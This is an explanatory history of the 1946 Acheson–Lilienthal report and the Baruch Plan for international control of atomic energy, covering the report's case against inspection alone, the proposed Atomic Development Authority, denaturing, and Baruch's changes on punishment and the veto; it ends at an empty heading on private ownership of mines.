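# The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan as Precedents for International Control of Dangerous Technology

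## How the United States came to propose international control of atomic energy

In the 1940s, scientists and officials used "international control" to mean placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. The United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, proposed such control in 1946. Two documents set out the scheme. Five consultants wrote the first, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 16 March 1946, for the State Department. The second, the Baruch Plan, took most of its design from that report but changed it in important ways. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union never agreed to it, and tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

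### Fission and the materials for a bomb

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron, an uncharged particle in an atom's core, strikes a nucleus of a suitable kind of uranium, the nucleus can break in two and release a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, creating a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery of fission became public in early 1939, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). By August the physicist Leo Szilard had concluded from new experiments that uranium could sustain a chain reaction under certain conditions, and his *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939) went to President Franklin D. Roosevelt that October.

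A reactor holds the chain reaction at a steady rate and produces heat, which can drive a power station. In a bomb the reaction runs away in about a millionth of a second. Both need fissionable material, the 1946 term for uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction. The useful form of uranium, uranium-235, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal, and engineers have to separate it from uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists then extract it from the used fuel.

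Producing these materials was the hard part of making a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, built enormous separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, but the first bombs still came slowly. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, set out the schedule in April 1945 in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. He expected one bomb of the simpler "gun" design around 1 August, another before the end of the year, and then more about every sixty days. He scheduled the first test of the other design, implosion, for when he expected to have enough material.

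Reactors and bombs use the same materials, so a country with an atomic power industry already has most of what it needs for weapons. Military planners reached this conclusion in a paper for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, later published by the State Department, which said that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be "within a short step" of being able to make the bomb. Material made for bombs could also be used for power. Groves and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, pointed this out in November 1945 when answering a question about what to do with the bombs during negotiations. They wrote in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the explosive material would be useful for generating power some years later. A plan for international control therefore had to cover the atomic power industry as well as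 weapons.

### Proposals made in secret, 1944–1945

Roosevelt and Bush discussed "after-war control" as early as 9 October 1941, but nothing followed, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, part of its history of the Manhattan Project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the question to heads of government. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project only when he reached England. He met British Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that he urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to open talks on controlling it.

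Bohr's reasoning survives in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, which he later quoted at length in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). He argued that the American lead was temporary and that, without an agreement, it might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". He also argued that consulting the Soviet Union early about the shared danger, while it was still an ally, might create some of the trust that control would require. Zaidi and Dafoe note that his 1944 memorandum gave no specifics on verification, raw materials or what should become of existing weapons. His March 1945 memorandum was somewhat more specific. It proposed that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would recommend changes to the controls as the science advanced.

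Churchill opposed this. He hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would secure the peace after the war, and in September 1944, at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, New York, he got the President to sign a short agreement. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the project), the two leaders rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bush wrote that same month, in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942.

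Roosevelt did not show any of his advisers the Hyde Park agreement. Bush guessed its general content from a conversation with him a few days later and was alarmed. He told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that a secret Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb and eventually lead to a catastrophic war. At Stimson's urging, Bush and James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, wrote a memorandum at the end of September 1944. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation whose inspectors could enter laboratories, factories and military sites anywhere in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. They wanted to act quickly because of an estimate that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years.

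Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet test came just under five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum and four years after Hiroshima, so their estimate was much closer. But neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the memorandum's proposal to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945. His successor, Harry S. Truman, had only just learned that the bomb project existed.

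In May Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of top officials, to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Its members disagreed. James F. Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Bush and Conant still favoured exchanging information within an international organisation. The committee tentatively decided to pursue both nuclear superiority and political agreement. When Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June, he described an international control committee with complete power to inspect, and added that the United States should disclose no secrets until control was in place.

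Five days later, a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, finished its own warning. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck report, predicted that the American monopoly would last no more than a few years. It also warned that, without effective international control, an arms race was certain to follow the first revelation that the United States had the bomb. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes its recommendation that the government treat use of the bomb against Japan as a question of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency", and direct that policy above all towards an agreement on control. The scientists preferred a demonstration in an uninhabited place to an attack on a city. The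 Interim Committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and again supported military use.

It did, however, recommend telling the Soviets about the bomb beforehand, and perhaps suggesting later talks. At the Potsdam Conference on 24 July, Truman walked over to Joseph Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not bring up future talks. Stalin, whose spies had kept him well informed, said he hoped the Americans would use it to good effect against Japan. The early consultation among allies that Bohr had asked for never took place.

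### From the Washington declaration to the United Nations

After Hiroshima the American government was still divided, with Stimson and Byrnes now holding the opposing positions. According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, Stimson wanted to make Moscow a direct offer under which the United States might stop weapons work if the Soviets did the same, and might impound its existing bombs. He warned Truman against taking the matter to an international conference, where "loose debates" would win little favour from the Soviets. Byrnes opposed any cooperation on atomic energy. He went to London in September 1945 for the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, confident that the bomb would strengthen his negotiating position.

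Neither Stimson nor Byrnes prevailed. The Cabinet was unenthusiastic about Stimson's plan on 21 September, his last day in office, and spent the meeting discussing whether to share information about the bomb, which was not his main proposal. At the London conference, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket", and the talks ended with little progress. Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but he was in no hurry to negotiate about it.

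Byrnes acted because the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and William Mackenzie King, were due in Washington in mid-November. On 3 November, a week before the talks, he asked Bush for a policy paper. Bush proposed cooperation in successive stages under the United Nations, the kind of general international scheme that Stimson had advised against. Byrnes liked the proposal partly because it spared him from dealing directly with the Soviets on substantive matters.

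On 15 November 1945 the three leaders issued a joint declaration, which Bush had largely drafted. They recognised that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them (Truman Library, 1945). The State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* later called the second claim perhaps the most controversial, since some experts held that no other country could repeat the American effort. The leaders offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would reciprocate, but withheld detailed industrial know-how until there were enforceable safeguards, because military and industrial uses depended largely on the same processes. They acknowledged that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation "bent on aggression", and they called for a United Nations commission to work out proposals.

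That still required Soviet consent, which Byrnes sought in Moscow in December at a meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised him by agreeing, with one amendment, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The General Assembly would create the commission, but the commission would report to the Security Council and answer to it on matters of security. The Soviet Union could veto decisions in the Council, as could every permanent member, while the Assembly decided by majority and most of its members stood closer to Washington than to Moscow. On 23 December, Byrnes accepted the Soviet suggestion on reporting, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). The veto, later the subject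 of a quarrel, was therefore an issue in the commission's terms from the start.

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly passed its first resolution, creating the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada. The Assembly took the four tasks almost word for word from the November declaration. The UNAEC was to make specific proposals:

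- for exchanging basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- for controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to ensure that states used it only for peaceful purposes;
- for eliminating atomic weapons, and all other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that did not.

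### The committee, the board and the negotiator

The United States had now helped to create a commission without having a detailed plan to put before it. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government", so that whoever represented the country at the UNAEC would have something to work from. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, took the chair. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John J. McCloy, a lawyer who had been Assistant Secretary of War. At their first meeting, a week later, they decided that it made no sense to study safeguards apart from a plan, and that drawing one up needed people who could give it most of their time. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the letter with which he sent the result to Byrnes, names the five consultants they chose:

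- David E. Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that ran dams and power stations across the region, who chaired the board;
- Chester I. Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company;
- J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bombs were designed;
- Charles Allen Thomas, vice president and technical director of the Monsanto Chemical Company;
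- Harry A. Winne, a vice president of General Electric.

Lilienthal chaired the board, but Oppenheimer, its only physicist, was so influential that some later accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, put him at its head. The board followed Oppenheimer in making an international Atomic Development Authority the centre of its plan.

The consultants first met on 23 January and worked on little else for more than seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned scientists, industrialists and geologists. In their introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they admit that they began far apart and expected only to list some options with their strengths and limits. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan. They believed that others who went through the same process would reach a similar view. This was optimistic, because they were five Americans with full access to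 the secrets, while an international agreement would have to be negotiated between rival governments. Acheson's committee discussed two drafts with them before he forwarded the final version on 17 March. The State Department made it public on 28 March.

On the same day, 17 March, Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States at the UNAEC. Baruch was seventy-five and had served presidents since the First World War. Truman is usually said to have chosen him for his standing in Congress. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and Baruch could reassure members who feared that diplomats and scientists were about to give the bomb away. The Department of Energy's historians do not give this as Truman's reason, so it is a likely motive but not an established one. The fear itself is well documented. In polls of late September 1945, over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned and some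 70 per cent of the public objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Any workable plan would involve sharing some, and Acheson expected that national legislatures would need part of the information just to judge the proposals. Baruch leaned towards writing a fresh proposal and worried that the report, once public, would constrain him.

Later writers often treat the report and the plan as one, but they had different standing. The report was a study for the US government. Byrnes, in his foreword to Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, wrote that he was publishing it "not as a statement of policy" but as a basis for public discussion, and the board of consultants called it "a place to begin". The Baruch Plan was an official proposal to other governments. The State Department printed it as *Atomic energy. United States atomic energy proposals*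 (1946), with a subtitle describing it as a "statement of United States policy". The Soviet Union therefore never received a formal offer on the consultants' terms, only on Baruch's.

### Dates, August 1945 to August 1949

- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **15 November 1945:** Truman, Attlee and King call for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
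- **27 December 1945:** The American, British and Soviet governments release the communiqué of the Moscow conference.
- **24 January 1946:** The General Assembly creates the UNAEC.
- **16 March 1946:** Lilienthal's board completes its report.
- **14 June 1946:** Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC.
- **19 June 1946:** Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet counterproposal, which puts a ban on atomic weapons first.
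- **1 July 1946:** The United States carries out its first atomic test since the war.
- **30 December 1946:** The UNAEC adopts a report that follows the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.
- **4 January 1947:** Truman accepts Baruch's resignation.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

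## Why the report preferred international ownership to inspection

Under most early schemes for international control, nations would promise not to make atomic bombs, and an international body would send inspectors to check that they kept the promise. Bush and Conant had proposed worldwide inspection in 1944, and the General Assembly's resolution of January 1946 mentioned inspection. Lilienthal's board of consultants also started with inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (the formal title of the Acheson–Lilienthal report), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they had studied inspection in some detail and concluded unanimously that a ban policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security. They proposed instead that an international body should own and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy.

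### The argument against a ban with inspectors

The board's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Making atomic power and making atomic bombs are, for much of the way, the same activity.
2. If nations may produce fissionable material and have only promised not to put it in bombs, their rivals have little to rely on except that promise.
3. Nations that doubt each other's promises have a reason to cheat, because each fears that another will get the bomb first.
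4. Inspectors cannot make up for this, because they would know less than the people they inspected and the job would not attract good enough staff.
5. Nations must therefore give up the dangerous work altogether, and an international body must do it for them.

The board easily showed from physics that atomic power and weapons overlap, but the effect of this overlap on governments is harder to prove. The board gave the example of an agreement that lets a nation run a plutonium-producing reactor for power but forbids it to use the plutonium in a bomb. The nation then holds bomb material legally, and only its good faith and the inspectors keep it from making a bomb. The board thought such a ban would encourage secret evasion, because each government would suspect the others and so have a reason to start a secret programme of its own. Suspicion would be worse because a nation could build atomic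 bombs in secret and use them without warning. Governments were also already competing for uranium, and the board expected that rivalry to be far more powerful than the one over oil.

This argument is based on incentives, and the board did not test it against the record of earlier disarmament treaties. It assumes only that governments could not be sure of each other, which was hard to dispute in 1946, so it applies even if some would have kept a bargain that suited them.

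The board worked with a technical committee on inspection that the Manhattan Project had set up under Manson Benedict, an engineer who had worked on the uranium separation plants. It concluded that any system would need controls at every stage between the mine and the weapon, and on every route from one stage to the next, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. The controlling agency would need a large and highly skilled staff, would have to do its own research, and would have to know as much about each plant as the people who ran it. An agency that only inspected could not meet these conditions, because it would always be slow to learn of new methods, and its inspectors could hardly search for a factory that used a method they did not know about.

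The board put even more weight on the human difficulties. It cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one of the types used at Oak Ridge to separate uranium-235, would need 300 inspectors to give any real hope of catching diversion. They would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. They would be foreigners with special privileges looking into industrial secrets, and the board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Officials would sometimes obstruct, threaten or bribe them, or be accused of doing so, and every such incident would become a quarrel between governments. The number of inspectors was not impossible for a plant of that size, and the board objected mainly to the daily work and the kind of person who would agree to do it, writing that the work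 offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

The board still considered inspection a vital component of any system, but it wanted to give inspectors an easier question to answer. Under a simple ban on bombs, an inspector who finds a uranium mine has to work out what the owners mean to do with the ore. If only the international body may mine uranium, any other mine is a breach, whatever its owners intend. The board called the mere opening of such a mine a "red light". Similarly, a nation that built its own plutonium reactor would be in breach even if it said it wanted electricity.

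Someone would still have to find the mine or the reactor, and the board was less consistent about how hard that would be. In one chapter it argued that nobody should be able to hide the whole effort from mine to bomb, because it was so vast and involved so many separate and difficult undertakings. In an earlier chapter it had conceded that even a vast effort might be concealed, though it thought that control measures could reduce the danger. The earlier statement is safer, since the United States had just kept the Manhattan Project from most of Congress and from its own vice president, although not from Soviet spies. International ownership makes it much easier to judge whether a plant is illegal once somebody has found it. The board relied on the international body's knowledge to find such plants, because people who surveyed the world's uranium and built reactors themselves would have a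 better idea of where to look.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The board decided against proposing an international monopoly of all atomic activities. Barnard and colleagues explained that such a monopoly would upset industrial practice in the United States and elsewhere, and that the scheme might eventually lose support because of the resentment this caused. The monopoly would also create, to a lesser degree, the same irritation, suspicion and deceit that the board feared from inspection. These disadvantages might be great enough to make effective international control impossible.

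So the board looked for a line between dangerous and safe activities. It called an activity dangerous if, as it stood or with slight alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that material into weapons. A uranium mine was therefore dangerous, even though a nation would need several other kinds of plant before it had a bomb. The board was not concerned about quantities of material that were small compared with what a weapon needs.

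Many of the activities the report classed as safe depended on denaturing, which means mixing fissionable material with another isotope of the same element (a form with a different number of neutrons). The aim is to make the material hard to use in a bomb but still usable as reactor fuel. Because the isotopes are chemically alike, ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them.

| Activity | The board's view | Reason |
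|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material for everything else |
| Enriching uranium in the isotope 235 | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces bomb material, or could do so after minor changes |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Turns the material into a weapon |
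| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology | Safe | No reason at all to limit it on grounds of safety |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Diversion would be slow, difficult and conspicuous |

The power reactors mattered most, because without them there would be little atomic industry for nations and companies to run. The board had in mind plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. To make bombs from one, a nation would have to shut it down, process the fuel, remove the denaturing isotope and set up weapons plants. The board estimated that this might take two or three years and yield only a few weapons. It therefore thought that nations could own such reactors if their design, construction and operation were supervised.

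Even so, the safe industry would have to get its fuel from the dangerous one. The large plants that produced this fuel would also release a great deal of usable energy. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. About half of any large atomic power industry would therefore be an international monopoly, even if the charter left room for private enterprise.

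### Why control began at the mine

According to *United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out*, a history from Y-12, the former uranium separation site at Oak Ridge, the idea of controlling uranium mining came from Oppenheimer. It depends on uranium being the only substance found in nature in any significant quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. If nations could get atomic energy from a common material, no agency could watch every source of it. The board noted press reports that a high official expected atomic energy from materials such as clay before long.

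The Acheson–Lilienthal Report explained why uranium was indispensable to atomic weapons. Only the lightest and heaviest nuclei release energy on a large scale. The light ones do so by fusing, as they do in the sun, and the report's board of consultants expected that nobody would be able to maintain such reactions on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States set off a fusion explosion, the hydrogen bomb, in 1952, sooner than the board's wording suggested. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to start it, so weapons still required uranium.

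Thorium, another heavy metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but someone who starts with a fair amount of uranium can use it to produce bomb material. The board included thorium as a precaution, because it would make any leak of uranium through the controls more serious.

The geology of uranium and thorium made controlling them look manageable. The board accepted that both metals are fairly abundant across the world and that prospectors would discover many new sources. But it was advised that high concentrations occur only under very special conditions, so the areas to survey and control would be limited. Neither metal had much commercial use at the time, so few existing businesses would be in the way. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, attributes the emphasis on mining to a belief in 1946 that uranium was extremely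 scarce. The board claimed only that rich ore was concentrated in a few places. The plan depended on this, and would have been harder to run if poorer ores had become worth mining.

The board wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of lasting a decade or two, and did not claim that the physics and geology it relied on would hold forever. If other materials became usable, it thought that adding them to a working system would be easier than setting up the original system. The new agency's first job would be to control raw materials, before it took over any plants or bombs. The board left negotiators to decide when the United States would hand over its bombs.

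### What the Atomic Development Authority would do

The plan centred on an international body called the Atomic Development Authority. It would belong to the United Nations but have its own charter, with powers to own and lease property, mine, manufacture, do research, license, inspect and sell.

The Authority would own the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium or control them under leases. Its staff would run the mines and refineries, keep the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels. Its geologists would survey continuously for new deposits, which would require access to national territory. The board hoped that the area would shrink as they ruled places out, but the Authority would always keep the right to return to any region. The plan would have spared most factories permanent inspectors, but sending foreign surveyors into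 every country that might have uranium would have been a large exception to the board's promise of light inspection.

From the refineries the material would go to reactors and separation plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge, all of which the Authority would own and operate. The board considered these the most dangerous operations and saw an advantage in having one organisation design and guard them. The Authority could choose the separation method that was easiest to audit, leave a deposit unmined if it was hard to monitor, and arrange a plant so that missing material would be noticed quickly. It could also consider security when choosing operating staff. This would have been necessary because some of the people handling the material would presumably be citizens of the country where the plant stood. The board proposed recruiting internationally but did not otherwise work out how to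 deal with divided loyalties.

The board also wanted the Authority to do research, including research on atomic explosives, because knowledge of these weapons was in its infancy. If others made a discovery that the Authority didn't know about, it would not know what to look for or which activities had become dangerous. The board thought that a ban on further study would be hard to enforce and dangerous in itself. It applied the same reasoning to the separation plants at Oak Ridge, which were huge and used enormous amounts of power. Such plants would quite probably always be like that, but the board pointed out that this was "not a law of nature", and it wanted the Authority to be the first to learn of any smaller method.

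National and private users would then lease denatured fuel for their reactors from the Authority, which would still legally own it. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, receive advice and a licence, and lease the fuel. The Authority would review power reactors more strictly, and might inspect their construction to make sure that the operator could not readily convert the plant to making bomb material. It could not start licensing power reactors for several years, because its plants would not have made enough fuel before then. The board welcomed the delay as time for research on safe designs.

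The lease would give the Authority a right to enter any building that held its fuel. The board expected these visits to feel different from ordinary inspection because the visitors would be engineers and researchers from the Authority's own laboratories, who would come partly to help the operators and would notice anything odd while they were there. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let its representatives in. The board admitted that this raised many unanswered questions, and it did not say what would happen if the government refused.

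The board also expected an international agency with its own mines, reactors and laboratories to recruit better staff. It doubted that an agency that only policed would attract better people than the squads that had enforced Prohibition in the United States, whereas air transport, a growing field, had drawn able young people. The board thought scientists would join an agency that built reactors and looked for medical uses of radioactivity, and would then be available to detect cheating. This is one of the more persuasive arguments in the report. It explains why the agency that policed atomic energy also had to develop it, since a separate policing agency would have lacked experts.

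The board said much less about who would control the Authority. It suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, might oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American government agencies. Rival governments would still argue about which mines to work, where to put the plants, how to compensate the former owners and what to charge for electricity. The board listed most of these disputes and said that practical answers could be found, but it gave few.

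### If a state seized the plants on its soil

Every plant the Authority owned would stand on some nation's territory, and the board planned for the possibility that a government would send in troops and seize one.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report did not expect the Authority to resist if a country seized one of its plants. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it could be little more than a token against the host country's army. The first protection was that everyone would know what had happened, because a nation could not pass off the seizure of an international plant as research or a dispute over electricity prices. The report attached great importance to danger signals that the public would find clear and vivid.

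The next protection was time. Barnard and colleagues estimated that after a seizure, the nation would need "a year or more" to make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war. A first bomb might come sooner. The estimate depended on the Authority keeping its stocks of bomb material as small as good engineering allowed, denaturing them or holding them in weak concentrations where it could, and designing its plants to pose as little danger as possible. The board published no calculation for the figure, and had warned in its introduction that secrecy kept some facts out of the report.

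The board wanted the charter to include a systematic plan for spreading mines, plants and stockpiles among nations, so as to keep a strategic balance. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others could use the year to take over similar plants on theirs, so the aggressor would gain no lead. If the scheme failed, it would in effect leave several nations starting bomb programmes at about the same time and from about the same position. This met one of the criteria the board had set itself at the start, that a collapse should leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure compared with any other.

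The balance was also meant to reassure countries other than the United States. In 1946 all the big plants were on American soil, and the board acknowledged that other nations' only protection was American good intentions or secret projects of their own. They would feel safer only when the Authority had put similar plants inside their borders. The Authority would therefore allocate the dangerous plants among countries on strategic grounds. Each host could choose the site within its territory and would receive the by-product electricity or steam. The safe reactors could go to whichever nations bid most for them, which would favour countries short of coal, oil and water power.

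Including the Soviet Union in the balance would have meant building separation plants and plutonium reactors there, when it did not yet have any. The Authority would have owned the plants, but its legal ownership would have had no effect after a seizure. The board did not discuss this drawback at length. More generally, it accepted that knowledge would spread and that the American lead would disappear, because it thought both would happen anyway. It also said little about how other nations should respond to a seizure, beyond taking "all possible measures of defense". Baruch later tried to fill this gap with a system of punishments.

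### Denaturing and the April 1946 statement

Denaturing was the weakest premise in the plan. The board claimed that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured, making them unusable for effective explosives by any method then known unless someone removed the denaturing isotope. Removing it would take complex installations, though smaller ones than Oak Ridge or Hanford. The board doubted that a better bomb design could use the denatured material as it was, and thought this certainly impossible without a major scientific effort. But it added that developments which "do not appear to be in principle impossible" might change the situation.

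The press left out the qualifications. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the whole plan depended on it. Few outsiders could check these claims, since the technical facts were secret.

Groves then called together a group of the project's leading scientists. On 9 April, the State Department (1946) issued their statement explaining what the report meant, twelve days after publishing it. The twelve signatories included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos; Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium; and Benedict, whose committee had advised the board on inspection. Oppenheimer and Thomas, two of the report's five authors, also signed.

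The scientists correctly denied that the report had ever proposed to rely on denaturing alone. They estimated that building plants to remove the denaturant, and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs, would probably take between one and three years. If such plants already existed and were ready to run, the delay would fall to some months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

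Another sentence of the statement was more damaging: "In some cases denaturing will not completely preclude making atomic weapons". In those cases, which the scientists did not identify, it would only make the weapons much less effective. That is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the board had called denatured material unusable by known methods. The scientists still thought it most probable that denaturing would help within the proposed scheme, but they wanted more experience before judging its value precisely.

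The later evidence differs for the two materials, and on uranium the board was broadly right. Weakly enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations today, will not make a bomb unless it is enriched further, so the protection lasts as long as a nation has no enrichment plant, declared or secret. Engineers have since developed gas centrifuges, which need far less space and electricity than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, as the board had warned might happen. A secret plant is therefore harder to rule out than it was in 1946.

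The board was wrong to expect that the less suitable isotopes that build up in power reactors would spoil plutonium for weapons. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* concludes that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient and less efficient than others. No nation would need to remove the unwanted isotopes first, so the estimate of one to three years does not apply. According to Nuclear Policy 101, several scientists who advised on the report knew in 1946 that better weapon designs might overcome the problem, and American tests in the late 1940s proved such designs.

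People often cite a 1962 American test as proof that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…?*, recounts that the government revealed in 1977 that it had successfully exploded a weapon made with such plutonium, and released a few more facts in 1994, including a yield below 20 kilotons. The plutonium's exact composition is still disputed, so the test is weaker evidence about fuel from modern power stations than its fame suggests. The Academy's conclusion is more general and does not depend on that test.

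### What is left of the plan without denaturing

The case against inspection alone does not depend on denaturing. If denaturing fails, the case is if anything stronger, because a nation with its own power reactors is closer to a bomb than the board believed. The rule that any national uranium mine, enrichment plant or plutonium reactor is a breach still stands, as does the argument for giving the Authority its own research. Tracers remain safe, and small research reactors remain fairly safe because they hold and produce so little material, although inspectors would have to watch the total if one country had many of them.

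The plan can no longer count large power reactors as safe for nations to own. The board had let nations own them because it assumed that their fuel was no good for bombs and that a reactor with no extra uranium or thorium in it would produce no new fissionable material. The second assumption cannot be right for fuel denatured with uranium-238, which turns into usable plutonium inside a reactor. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), in a later set of slides on the report, removes nuclear power plants from the safe list with the words "on 2nd thought, not so safe". If the Authority had to own these as well, it would control nearly the whole atomic power industry, which is close to the complete monopoly that the board had rejected as too unpopular to last.

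The strategic balance also shortens the warning time. The scientists' longer estimate in the April statement assumed that the nation had no plant able to remove the denaturant. But to maintain the balance, the Authority would put separation plants in several countries, and a government that seized everything on its soil would get one ready to run. By the scientists' figures, denatured uranium would then delay it by months. With plutonium, it would not need the separation plant. The "year or more" after a seizure is therefore doubtful for the countries given separation plants to maintain the balance.

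The balance would still exist, since the other hosts would have the same plants and the same shorter delay, but governments would be more nervous. A year gives them time to confer, confirm what has happened and take over their own plants in response. If they have only a few months, each has more reason to act at the first rumour. The plan was supposed to remove the fear of a surprise programme, but much of that fear would have remained.

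The board expected its line between dangerous and safe activities to need correcting. It wrote that the line "will not stay fixed" and that no agency could deserve confidence unless it could re-examine the line. It gave the Authority the job of doing so continually. It also asked how the Authority could take back an activity left in national hands if new discoveries showed it to be dangerous, but offered no answer. Plutonium would have made this a practical problem. Governments would have built power stations under licence and come to depend on them, and the Authority would have had to ask for them back. The board left open whether such a decision would belong to the Authority, to individual nations, or to a United Nations body such as the Security Council, where any permanent member could have blocked it.

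## Punishment and the veto: what Baruch changed

The board of consultants had suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Atomic Development Authority, but had not discussed the veto. Baruch (1946) addressed it directly in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UNAEC on 14 June. He told the delegates that punishment lay "at the very heart" of the security system and that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking an atomic agreement.

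Baruch took most of the rest from the report, including the Authority's research on explosives, its licensing of safe activities and the distribution of dangerous plants among nations. He was more cautious about denaturing, which he thought the public had overestimated. The table compares his terms with those Barnard and colleagues recommended in March.

| Subject | The report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, June 1946 |
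|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and does all the mining | The Authority brings supplies "under its dominion", and the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | The form of control varies, but the Authority must manage any plant whose uranium or thorium could be put to dangerous use |
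| Plants making fissionable material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority has complete managerial control and owns the product |
| Punishment | No penalties; other nations respond to a clear warning | The treaty fixes penalties for five kinds of violation |
| Veto | Not discussed | Does not apply to punishment for atomic violations |
| The Authority's role | Does the dangerous work, and licenses and inspects the rest | The same, within a treaty that also punishes violators |

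### Private ownership of mines

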